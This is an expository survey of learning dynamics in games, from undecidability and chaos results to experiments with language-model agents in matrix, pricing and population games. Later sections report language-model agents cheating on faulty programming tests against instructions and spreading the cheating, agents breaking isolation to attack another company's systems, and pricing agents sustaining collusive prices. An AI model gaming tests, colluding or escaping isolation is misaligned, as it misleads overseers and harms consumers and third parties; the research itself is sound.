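A designer who knows all the payoffs and can compute an equilibrium in advance can start the agents there, but whether they stay depends on how they keep learning. In Jordan's game, three agents that start at the equilibrium and keep adjusting by a smooth uncoupled rule may drift away after a small disturbance, even though no agent at the equilibrium could gain by changing only its own strategy.

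## Games in which the course of learning cannot be predicted

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that no algorithm can always tell whether play will ever enter a given region, even if the payoffs, the learning rule and the starting strategies are all known exactly. This matters because a designer might accept agents that never settle, provided their behaviour is predictable. For example, two pricing programs that repeat the same weekly cycle may do no harm.

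Their learning rule is the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time version of a standard no-regret rule called multiplicative weights. Two agents have the same payoff matrix $A$ and start with the same mixed strategy $x$, so their strategies stay identical. The probability of each action grows in proportion to how much better it does than the agent's current average:

$$\frac{\dot x_k}{x_k}=(Ax)_k-x^{\top}Ax.$$

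### How a payoff matrix imitates other systems

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, showed that with a suitable payoff matrix, the replicator dynamic can approximate essentially any smooth motion in a bounded space, as closely and for as long as one likes. The motion can be this complicated even though an action's payoff in these games is only a weighted sum of the opponent's probabilities.

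Each product of variables gets its own action. Suppose $u$ grows at the rate $uv$ and $v$ shrinks at the rate $u$. Let $P=uv$ and $Q=u$. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, so $P$ grows at the rate $P-Q$, and $Q$ grows at the rate $P$. Both rates are now weighted sums of $P$ and $Q$, and the weights become the payoffs. Action P earns 1 against P and −1 against Q, and action Q earns 1 against P. All other payoffs are 0, including those of a third action. If the agents start with probabilities in the ratio $P:Q:1$, the replicator dynamic follows the path of the original system, though perhaps at a different speed.

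This works for any motion described by polynomials, and polynomials can approximate any smooth motion. Andrade and his co-authors applied it to Edward Lorenz's 1963 equations, the standard example of chaos, in which two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. The resulting game has 11 actions and reproduces the Lorenz equations exactly.

The agents in this game still have vanishing regret. Integrating the replicator equation gives the total amount by which always playing action $k$ would have beaten the agent's actual play up to time $T$:

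$$\int_0^T\left[(Ax)_k-x^{\top}Ax\right]dt=\ln\frac{x_k(T)}{x_k(0)}\le\ln\frac{1}{x_k(0)}.$$

If the action started with probability 1/11, this total never exceeds 2.4, whatever path the agents take. Its average over 1,000 units of time is at most 0.0024. The record of play therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium while the strategies keep moving chaotically.

### A game that runs a computer

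The undecidability proof uses a Turing machine, a model computer with a finite program and an endless tape of digits. The machine reads one digit at a time, may change it, and moves one place left or right. Three whole numbers fully describe the machine and its tape at any moment. The first gives the program's current internal state. The second contains the digit being read and those to its right, in reverse order, and the third contains the digits to its left. If the machine is reading the 4 in 27415, the second and third numbers are 514 and 27. Moving one place to the right changes them to 51 and 274.

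In earlier work on fluid dynamics, Cardona and colleagues had produced polynomial equations that carry such numbers from each step of the computation to the next. The equations describe a point moving on a sphere in 18 dimensions. Andrade and colleagues turn them into a matrix game by the method above, this time without approximation. The payoff matrix encodes the program, and the starting strategy encodes the input tape. Play enters a certain region of strategies if and only if the machine halts with the output that region represents.

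A single payoff matrix is enough to make the course of learning impossible to predict in general, because learning in that game can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. An algorithm that could predict whether play in this game reaches a given region from a given starting point would solve the halting problem.

Andrade and his co-authors conclude that convergence to equilibrium is also undecidable, because it is a special case of reaching a region. This conclusion needs further argument, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the region in their proof represents a halted computer, not the neighbourhood of an equilibrium.

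### What rounding does to the construction

The game may need about $10^{17}$ actions, although this bound is probably far too high. It also needs exact real numbers. The sphere has room for arbitrarily long tapes only because large numbers are mapped close together near one pole. If one side of the tape holds 100 digits, the corresponding point lies within $10^{-98}$ of the pole. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, which is too few to distinguish such tapes. Random noise in the strategies would also make them indistinguishable.

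Real learning programs also update in discrete steps. Multiplicative weights follows the replicator dynamic closely at first, but the bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. Andrade and his co-authors could therefore prove only that, for any fixed number of computing steps, a small enough step size lets multiplicative weights simulate every machine for which that number is enough to settle whether it halts. The halting problem is decidable for those machines, since one can run them for that many steps. Whether multiplicative weights can simulate a computer without a time limit is an open question.

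With fixed-precision arithmetic and no randomness, there are only finitely many strategies, so play must eventually repeat. In principle, one can therefore answer any question about where play goes by simulating it. But with ten free probabilities stored to 16 digits each, play could pass through up to $10^{160}$ combinations before repeating.

### Fast learners on two roads

Chaos doesn't require such an elaborate game. Suppose many drivers choose between two roads each day. If a share $x$ of them takes the first road, the delay is $0.7x$ there and $0.3(1-x)$ on the second. In equilibrium 30% take the first road, and both delays are 0.21. Each driver uses multiplicative weights with learning rate $a$, so the share changes from day to day as follows:

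$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}}=\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}\,e^{-a(x_t-0.3)}.$$

With $a=5$, if drivers start evenly split, the share on the first road is 27% the next day and almost exactly 30% the day after. The equilibrium becomes unstable once $a$ exceeds about 9.5. With $a=12$, the share ends up alternating between about 54% and 6%, because all the drivers react to the previous day's traffic at once.

With $a=20$, the drivers end up in a three-day cycle of 87%, almost 0% and 3%. These shares average exactly 30%, so a monthly traffic count would suggest that the drivers had found the equilibrium, although their average delay is 0.37. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a rule of this kind with a three-step cycle also has cycles of every other length, as well as uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle.

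This game has a potential, and slow learners reach its equilibrium, but fast learners may not. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a similar population in which half the agents learn three times as fast as the others. Play settles when both learning rates are low and becomes unstable or chaotic as they rise together. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos even with two players who have two actions each, and argues that cycles and chaos are possible whenever players switch actions quickly, whatever their reasons.

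Human players' choices can also cycle. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups play a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups fell into stable cycles, although economists had argued that such reasoning would bring players to equilibrium.

### Predicting where play ends up

A more modest aim is to predict the set of outcomes in which play ends up, but not the path it takes. One can draw a graph with a node for each joint action and an arrow for every change by a single agent that doesn't lower that agent's payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of nodes that can all reach one another and that no arrow leaves. It may be a single pure equilibrium or a large set that the agents move through forever.

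The following game has one of each kind. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

If both agents choose from A and B, they cycle through four cells, and neither gains by switching to C. If both play C, neither gains by changing its action. The starting point determines which of these two sinks they reach.

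*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) computes the odds by moving the agents along the arrows at random, with probabilities proportional to the gains. Suppose agent 1 starts with A and agent 2 with C. Agent 1 can gain 1 by switching to C, while agent 2 can gain 1 by switching to A or 2 by switching to B. The agents therefore end at C, C with probability 1/4 and in the cycle with probability 3/4. From B, C, the probability of ending at C, C is 3/8. If all nine starting points are equally likely, the overall probability of ending there is 1/4.

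These random moves approximate a noisy version of the replicator dynamic that starts near a pure joint action. Finding the sinks takes time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table, and computing the odds of reaching each one takes time that grows at most as about the 4/3 power of the number of arrows. Ties are the main difficulty, because a move that leaves an agent's payoff unchanged happens far more slowly than one that raises it. If the agents can leave a group of nodes only through ties, they have time to circulate within it first. The algorithm calculates how often they visit each node in the group, merges the group into one node, and weights its exits accordingly. A pure Nash equilibrium that agents can leave through a tie may not belong to any sink.

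For agents that start with mixed strategies, Hakim and her co-authors estimated the odds of each outcome by simulation. They generated random games with 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 actions per player, sampled starting points, and ran the noisy dynamic repeatedly from each. They stopped once the estimated distribution over outcomes was within 1% of its final value. They could reach this accuracy for fairly large games on a laptop.

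This doesn't contradict the undecidability theorem, because knowing the sink doesn't tell us which parts of it play will visit or when. In 2023, Biggar and Shames proved that each set in which the replicator dynamic can keep recurring in the long run contains at least one sink equilibrium. The set may be larger than the sink equilibrium, and nobody knows when the two coincide. For compactly described games on networks, finding the sinks is PSPACE-complete.

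### How often random games are hard to learn

None of this tells a designer how common such trouble is. One way to find out is to draw payoffs at random, hold them fixed, and let simulated agents learn. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, did this for two players with 50 actions each. Each agent keeps a score $Q_k$ for every action and updates it with the action's current expected payoff $\pi_k$:

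$$Q_k\leftarrow(1-\alpha)Q_k+\pi_k,\qquad x_k\propto e^{\beta Q_k}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the agents forget faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes them respond more strongly to differences in score. Economists have found that rules of this type describe human learning in simple games reasonably well.

Play usually settled when the payoffs were close to zero-sum and memory was short. With long memory and unrelated payoffs, it usually cycled or became chaotic. The most complicated chaos appeared with long memory and a correlation of about −0.6 between the players' payoffs. An action's probability could drop as low as $10^{-72}$ and later rise sharply. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, because motion with so many independent directions would take an unrealistic amount of data to forecast.

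Even when these agents settle, they are generally not in a Nash equilibrium, because forgetting stabilises play partly by keeping it close to random. If payoffs stop changing, each score approaches $\pi_k/\alpha$, so probabilities become proportional to $e^{(\beta/\alpha)\pi_k}$. With $\alpha=\beta$, an agent still plays an action 37% as often as the best one when its payoff is 1 lower.

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the experiment to as many as five players. Because payoff tables grow quickly as players are added, they had to reduce the number of actions per player from 50 in two-player games to 12, 6 and 4 in games with three, four and five players. For each setting, they ran the rule from 500 random starting points for up to 500,000 steps. They counted play as settled if no probability varied by more than 1%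 over 10,000 steps.

The range of settings in which play failed to settle grew with the number of players. For games with very many actions and unrelated payoffs, Sanders and his co-authors calculate that play settles on a unique fixed point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}>\sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

where $p$ is the number of players and $\beta$ is rescaled to allow for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. Agents in a larger group must therefore forget faster, or respond less to what they have learned. In two-player zero-sum games any forgetting at all is enough, but with three or more players chaos survives some forgetting. If payoffs are positively correlated, long memory usually leads to one of several fixed points instead of chaos.

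### Best-reply cycles as a warning sign

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a property of the payoff table that predicts whether agents will settle. They had two players take turns, each making its best reply to the other's last action, until play reached a pure equilibrium or a cycle. Their predictor compares the number of actions each player uses in cycles with the number of pure equilibria. The game in the table above has one pure equilibrium and one cycle, in which each player uses two actions. The predicted rate of failure is therefore 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3, which is not far from the 3/4 obtained with random moves.

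In tests on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player and 100 starting points per game, the predictor accounted for more than 75% of the variation in failure rates for each of six learning rules, including fictitious play, the replicator dynamic and a rule that tries to anticipate the opponent's learning. Best-reply cycles become more common as games grow larger and more competitive. With ten actions per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of games have at least one such cycle.

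Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, calculate how the relation between two players' payoffs affects equilibria and cycles. If the players have ten actions each and always receive the same payoff, a random game has about 5.3 pure equilibria on average and no best-response cycles apart from these equilibria. With independent payoffs, the average is one pure equilibrium, and the longest cycle grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions. Only about one in 9,000 zero-sum games of this size has a pure equilibrium. But the predictor would underestimate how well some learning rules converge in zero-sum games, since optimistic learners can reach mixed equilibria there.

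### Large random games that a simple rule solves

A theorem about games with many players seems to suggest the opposite. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule with a one-round memory. In each round, each agent switches to a best reply to the others' last actions with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats its last action. When the number of players is large compared with the number of actions, in all but an exponentially small share of random games that have a pure equilibrium, this rule eventually reaches one with probability 1 from every starting point. No rule with so little memory can do this in every game that has a pure equilibrium.

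In large games, play can leave a cycle in many ways. With 30 players, several usually have a better action available at any moment, and which of them moves is random. The games in the impossibility proofs contain a cycle in which only one player at a time has a better action. Every cycle has this property when two players take turns making best replies.

The same researchers consider games with few players and many actions in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026). They call a game connected if best replies can lead from any joint action that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected approaches about 1.3% for three players and 0.002% for four as the number of actions grows. For two players it approaches 100%, which fits the frequent failures that Pangallo and his co-authors found.

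The theorem has no time limit, whereas Sanders and his co-authors stopped after 500,000 steps. Thirty players with two actions each have about a billion joint actions, and a random game of this size has one pure equilibrium on average. Johnston and colleagues expect their rule to take exponential time. The theorem also does not cover the roughly 37% of large random games that have no pure equilibrium. Its rule relies on chance to break out of cycles, while the agents in the chaos experiments adjust mixed strategies deterministically. Those agents can therefore behave chaotically in a game that the theorem's rule would solve very slowly.

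The game that simulates a computer works only if its payoffs take exact values, and payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of matching them. The game therefore proves that prediction can fail, but not that it fails often.

### How closely random games resemble real ones

When payoffs are random, the payoffs from one joint action are unrelated to those from any other. In real interactions, similar actions usually have similar consequences, and many agents hardly affect one another. Counting all games equally also gives almost no weight to some important classes. Potential games, which include models of traffic congestion, make up a vanishing share of large random games, although congestion is common. Johnston and his co-authors can extend their theorem to any class that contains a fixed share of the games with a pure equilibrium, but not to classes this rare.

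Pangallo and his co-authors compare random games with the random ecosystems that Robert May studied in the 1970s. May found that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, yet many real ones have lasted a long time. This suggested that real ecosystems have features that random ones lack, and ecologists have been trying to identify them ever since. But it isn't clear that real games are stable. Markets, auctions and internet traffic are complicated and competitive, and random games tend to have cycles under those conditions.

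A little common interest between players can keep play from cycling. Karelas and his co-authors cite a 2024 result by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini about two-player games in which each joint action gives both players the same payoff with probability $p$, and independent payoffs otherwise. If $p$ is zero, alternating best replies in a large game usually end in a cycle. For any fixed $p$ above zero, even 0.05, they reach a pure equilibrium with high probability.

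## Experiments with learning AI agents

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, although many of these systems will have to adapt to one another in use. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the risks this creates. One is "destabilising dynamics", which include feedback loops, cycles, chaos, abrupt shifts in the behaviour of a whole group, and conditions that drift away from those the agents were trained for. The report also warns that errors that do little harm in one system can compound in a network. It supports this with research that includes a study of the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

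Experiments can show how particular AI agents behave together. They can show that play settled, that it settled at an equilibrium, or that the outcome was good, but these findings are easy to confuse. In the resource game, agents that always grab have settled at an equilibrium with a poor outcome. With a discount factor of 0.6, agents that always show restraint have settled on a good outcome that is not an equilibrium.

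### Language models in repeated matrix games

Some small language models don't settle even in very simple games. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play four two-action games against copies of themselves. Each of the 19,200 pairs played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. On average, an agent switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time. An agent that picked at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time, so the agents were following a pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B switched after every round in 91.5% of cases.

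In one of these games, called Harmony, action A is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents get 5 if they both choose A, and nothing if they both choose B. In 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents, both agents alternated between A and B throughout. In about three quarters of these pairs, the two agents chose the same action each round, so each averaged 2.5 per round, half of what they would have got by always choosing A. Their play was predictable but was not an equilibrium. The games lasted only ten rounds, too few to show whether the alternation would have continued.

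When each agent could send the other a short, non-binding message before every round, switching fell to 18.9% and payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 per round, depending on the game. The messages also made mutual cooperation more common in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent does better in any single round by defecting. Play in that game became steadier and more profitable, but it moved away from the one-round equilibrium of mutual defection.

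Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, measured how far language models' play was from equilibrium. Four models with 8 to 72 billion parameters played four games for 50 rounds, with 10 or 15 runs per setting. The study compared how often each player chose each action with the frequencies in the nearest Nash equilibrium. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and the distance ranges from 0 for constant defection to 2 for constant cooperation.

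The three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, so their distance from equilibrium was 2.00. The smallest model nearly always defected, and its distance was 0.04. Requiring the largest Llama model to reason step by step before choosing brought it to the equilibrium, reducing its distance from 2.00 to 0.00, but also lowered its payoff from 3 to about 1.

A low distance from equilibrium can also be misleading. Suppose two players in matching pennies alternate between heads and tails in step. Each plays heads half the time, as in equilibrium, so the distance is zero. But one player wins every round, and the other could win every round instead by shifting its pattern by one round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found cases like this, in which the loser never adapted.

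A high distance is also hard to interpret because the measure refers to the one-round game. In a repeated game with no known end, constant cooperation can be an equilibrium if each player would respond to a defection by defecting. Unbroken cooperation can't show whether the players would do so. In mixed pairs, however, the larger models stopped cooperating with the small model that defected, so their cooperation with one another may depend on the threat of defection.

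The larger models stopped cooperating reliably when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In 48 random games with neutral labels, a 72-billion-parameter model came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of games, while a 70-billion-parameter model never did.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that language models' average regret shrank over time in many repeated games, both standard and randomly generated. Shrinking regret implies only that the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weak form of equilibrium.

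### Pricing agents

Pricing is the best-studied case, because regulators worry that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. In 2020 Calvano and co-authors showed that this can happen with Q-learning, a classic method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. Their agents held prices above the one-round equilibrium and answered a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. Critics replied that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors could easily exploit them.

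Language models do not need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, plus notes it had written for itself. Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the one-round equilibrium under both prompts. Under the prompt that emphasized long-run profit more, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist owning both would have. They report that the results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

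Whether these high prices are an equilibrium depends on how the rival would respond to a price cut. In this market model, the one-round equilibrium price is about 1.47 and gives each seller a profit of 0.22 per period. The monopoly price is about 1.92 and gives each 0.34. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price can earn 0.41 for one period. If its rival then returned to 1.47 permanently, the cut would be profitable only with a discount factor below about 0.39, so for more patient sellers the high price is an equilibrium of the repeated game. If the rival did not react, the cut would be profitable at any discount factor.

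Some evidence suggests that the agents expect a reaction. On average, a price cut by one agent led the other to charge less for several periods. Fish and colleagues also reset saved runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. They did not measure whether an agent could have earned more with a different strategy.

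*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each condition. The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a discount factor of 0.

| Sellers | Periods to converge | Average price | Above 1.47 |
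|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | Did not converge | 1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | Did not converge | 1.51 | 3% |

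Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, though it survived when one of two patient sellers used a smaller model (21%). The table overstates the evidence for fragility in larger markets because its last column always uses the equilibrium price for two sellers. With the same demand parameters, the equilibrium price for five sellers is about 1.31, so their prices were still about 15% above equilibrium. The price of 2.00 with three sellers is exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size.

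A run counted as converged once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, so two sellers whose prices rose and fell together would pass even though their prices never settled.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) combined much longer runs with a direct measure of equilibrium, at least for standard learning rules. In their market, the cheaper seller gets all the customers. They tested all 28 pairings of seven rules, including each rule against itself, with ten runs of ten million periods for each pairing. Their measure, NashConv, adds up what each seller could gain by switching to its best reply. It exceeded 5% of a monopolist's profit in only three pairings. In the other 25, prices ended close to cost, where the one-round equilibrium lies.

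Half of the pairings in which both rules learn only from the profits they actually make needed more than about 600,000 periods to settle, and some needed several million. Pairs of rules that could work out what every possible price would have earned settled within 10,000 periods. UCB, a rule that favours actions it knows little about, was an exception to the general pattern. When it played against itself, prices stayed near the maximum.

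Language-model agents that set a price every period and saw the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices high in runs of 300 periods, which left consumers with 15% of the total surplus. In the same market, agents that saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods moved to prices near cost within 2,000 periods, which left consumers with 95%. In a market with less intense competition, hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded equilibrium. An auditor who examined only the model and its prompt would miss these effects.

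The outcome could also depend on the path prices took. In one run with three sellers that saw the full history, prices repeatedly fell towards cost and jumped back up. In a run with four, early attempts to raise prices failed, but from period 74 all four charged the maximum and shared the profit equally. Because there was only one run of each, the difference may be due to chance rather than the number of sellers.

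The four sellers had settled on an outcome that was not an equilibrium of the one-round game, since any of them could have almost quadrupled its profit for one period by charging slightly less. Bichler and colleagues do not claim the outcome was an equilibrium of the repeated game either. To establish that, they would have to let one seller try other strategies while its rivals reacted as they normally do.

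### Populations of many agents

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and succeed if they choose the same word. Agreement on any one word is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone no longer matches anyone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that populations of language models nearly always reach agreement. Chance can decide which word wins in small populations, but above a certain size the same word wins every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The winning word was sometimes not the one a single agent would prefer.

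A population in equilibrium may still be easy to move, because a Nash equilibrium is defined only by what happens when one agent changes at a time. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) cites earlier measurements of the share of agents that must stubbornly promote another word before everyone adopts it. Depending on the model, the share ranges from 2% (about five agents in a population of 256) to 67%, compared with 25% in experiments with people.

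Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads. The agents were given programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did.

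In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the cheating neighbours caused the difference, because seeing honest neighbours fail the test can also lead agents to cheat. In a separate experiment in which all six neighbours failed honestly, 14% of agents cheated.

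Vaid's experiments with smaller teams give stronger evidence, because they changed only what agents saw. With GPT-4.1, for example, adding one accepted cheat to the team's record raised the share of cheaters from 9% to 86%. After an honest agent posted a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record marked an earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it did not say whether the cheat had been accepted. A single early event can therefore change what a whole group does later, but it doesn't always. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

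These experiments do not test for equilibrium. The agents had no defined payoffs, so there is no way to calculate whether a cheating agent would have gained by returning to honest work. The experiments also do not show that behaviour had settled, since cheating was still increasing when the runs on the first problem ended.

Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared message board during a security test and attacked another company's systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that bad behaviour seems to have spread through the group, but that the strength of this effect is unclear. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been easier to influence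 than others.

### From experiments to guarantees

An experiment tests a few models in a few games for a limited time. If all ten runs of a condition stabilize, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Short runs can also miss rare breakdowns. If high prices had a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing in each period, about nine in ten runs of 100 periods would show no collapse.

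Results from one model may not carry over to another. In Vaid's team experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, while most other models often copied the cheat. A company has to retest its agents after it updates the model, the prompt or the information they see.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tries to close this gap by proving that agents who reason in a certain way eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. These agents form beliefs about one another's strategies from past play, draw one possible strategy at random according to those beliefs, and plan a good reply to it. The result is compatible with the impossibility results for simple learning rules because these agents use both memory and randomness.

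The proof assumes that each agent's initial beliefs don't rule out how the others actually play, and it excludes games like rock-paper-scissors. Kang's simulations, in which copies of a 27-billion-parameter model played five repeated games, agree with the theory. Only experiments can show whether other models reason in the required way.

Experiments can also show which outcome agents reach when the theorems allow several. In a repeated pricing game with patient sellers, prices near cost and near the monopoly level can both be equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one a given pair of agents will reach. The pricing studies show that the outcome can depend on details such as whether agents see each other's past prices. Experiments can also disprove general claims, since one well-documented case of agents cycling is enough to refute a claim that agents of that kind always settle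 into a stable outcome.

The method that Fish and colleagues used to alter an agent's notes could also help test for equilibrium. An experimenter could reset a run to an earlier point, make one agent cut its price, and let its rival respond. If the cut raised that agent's long-run profit, the original play was not an equilibrium. Failing to find a profitable change would prove much less, because any search can cover only a tiny fraction of the alternative strategies. With two sellers, 21 possible prices and a memory of 100 periods, a strategy could respond differently to each of about $10^{264}$ histories.
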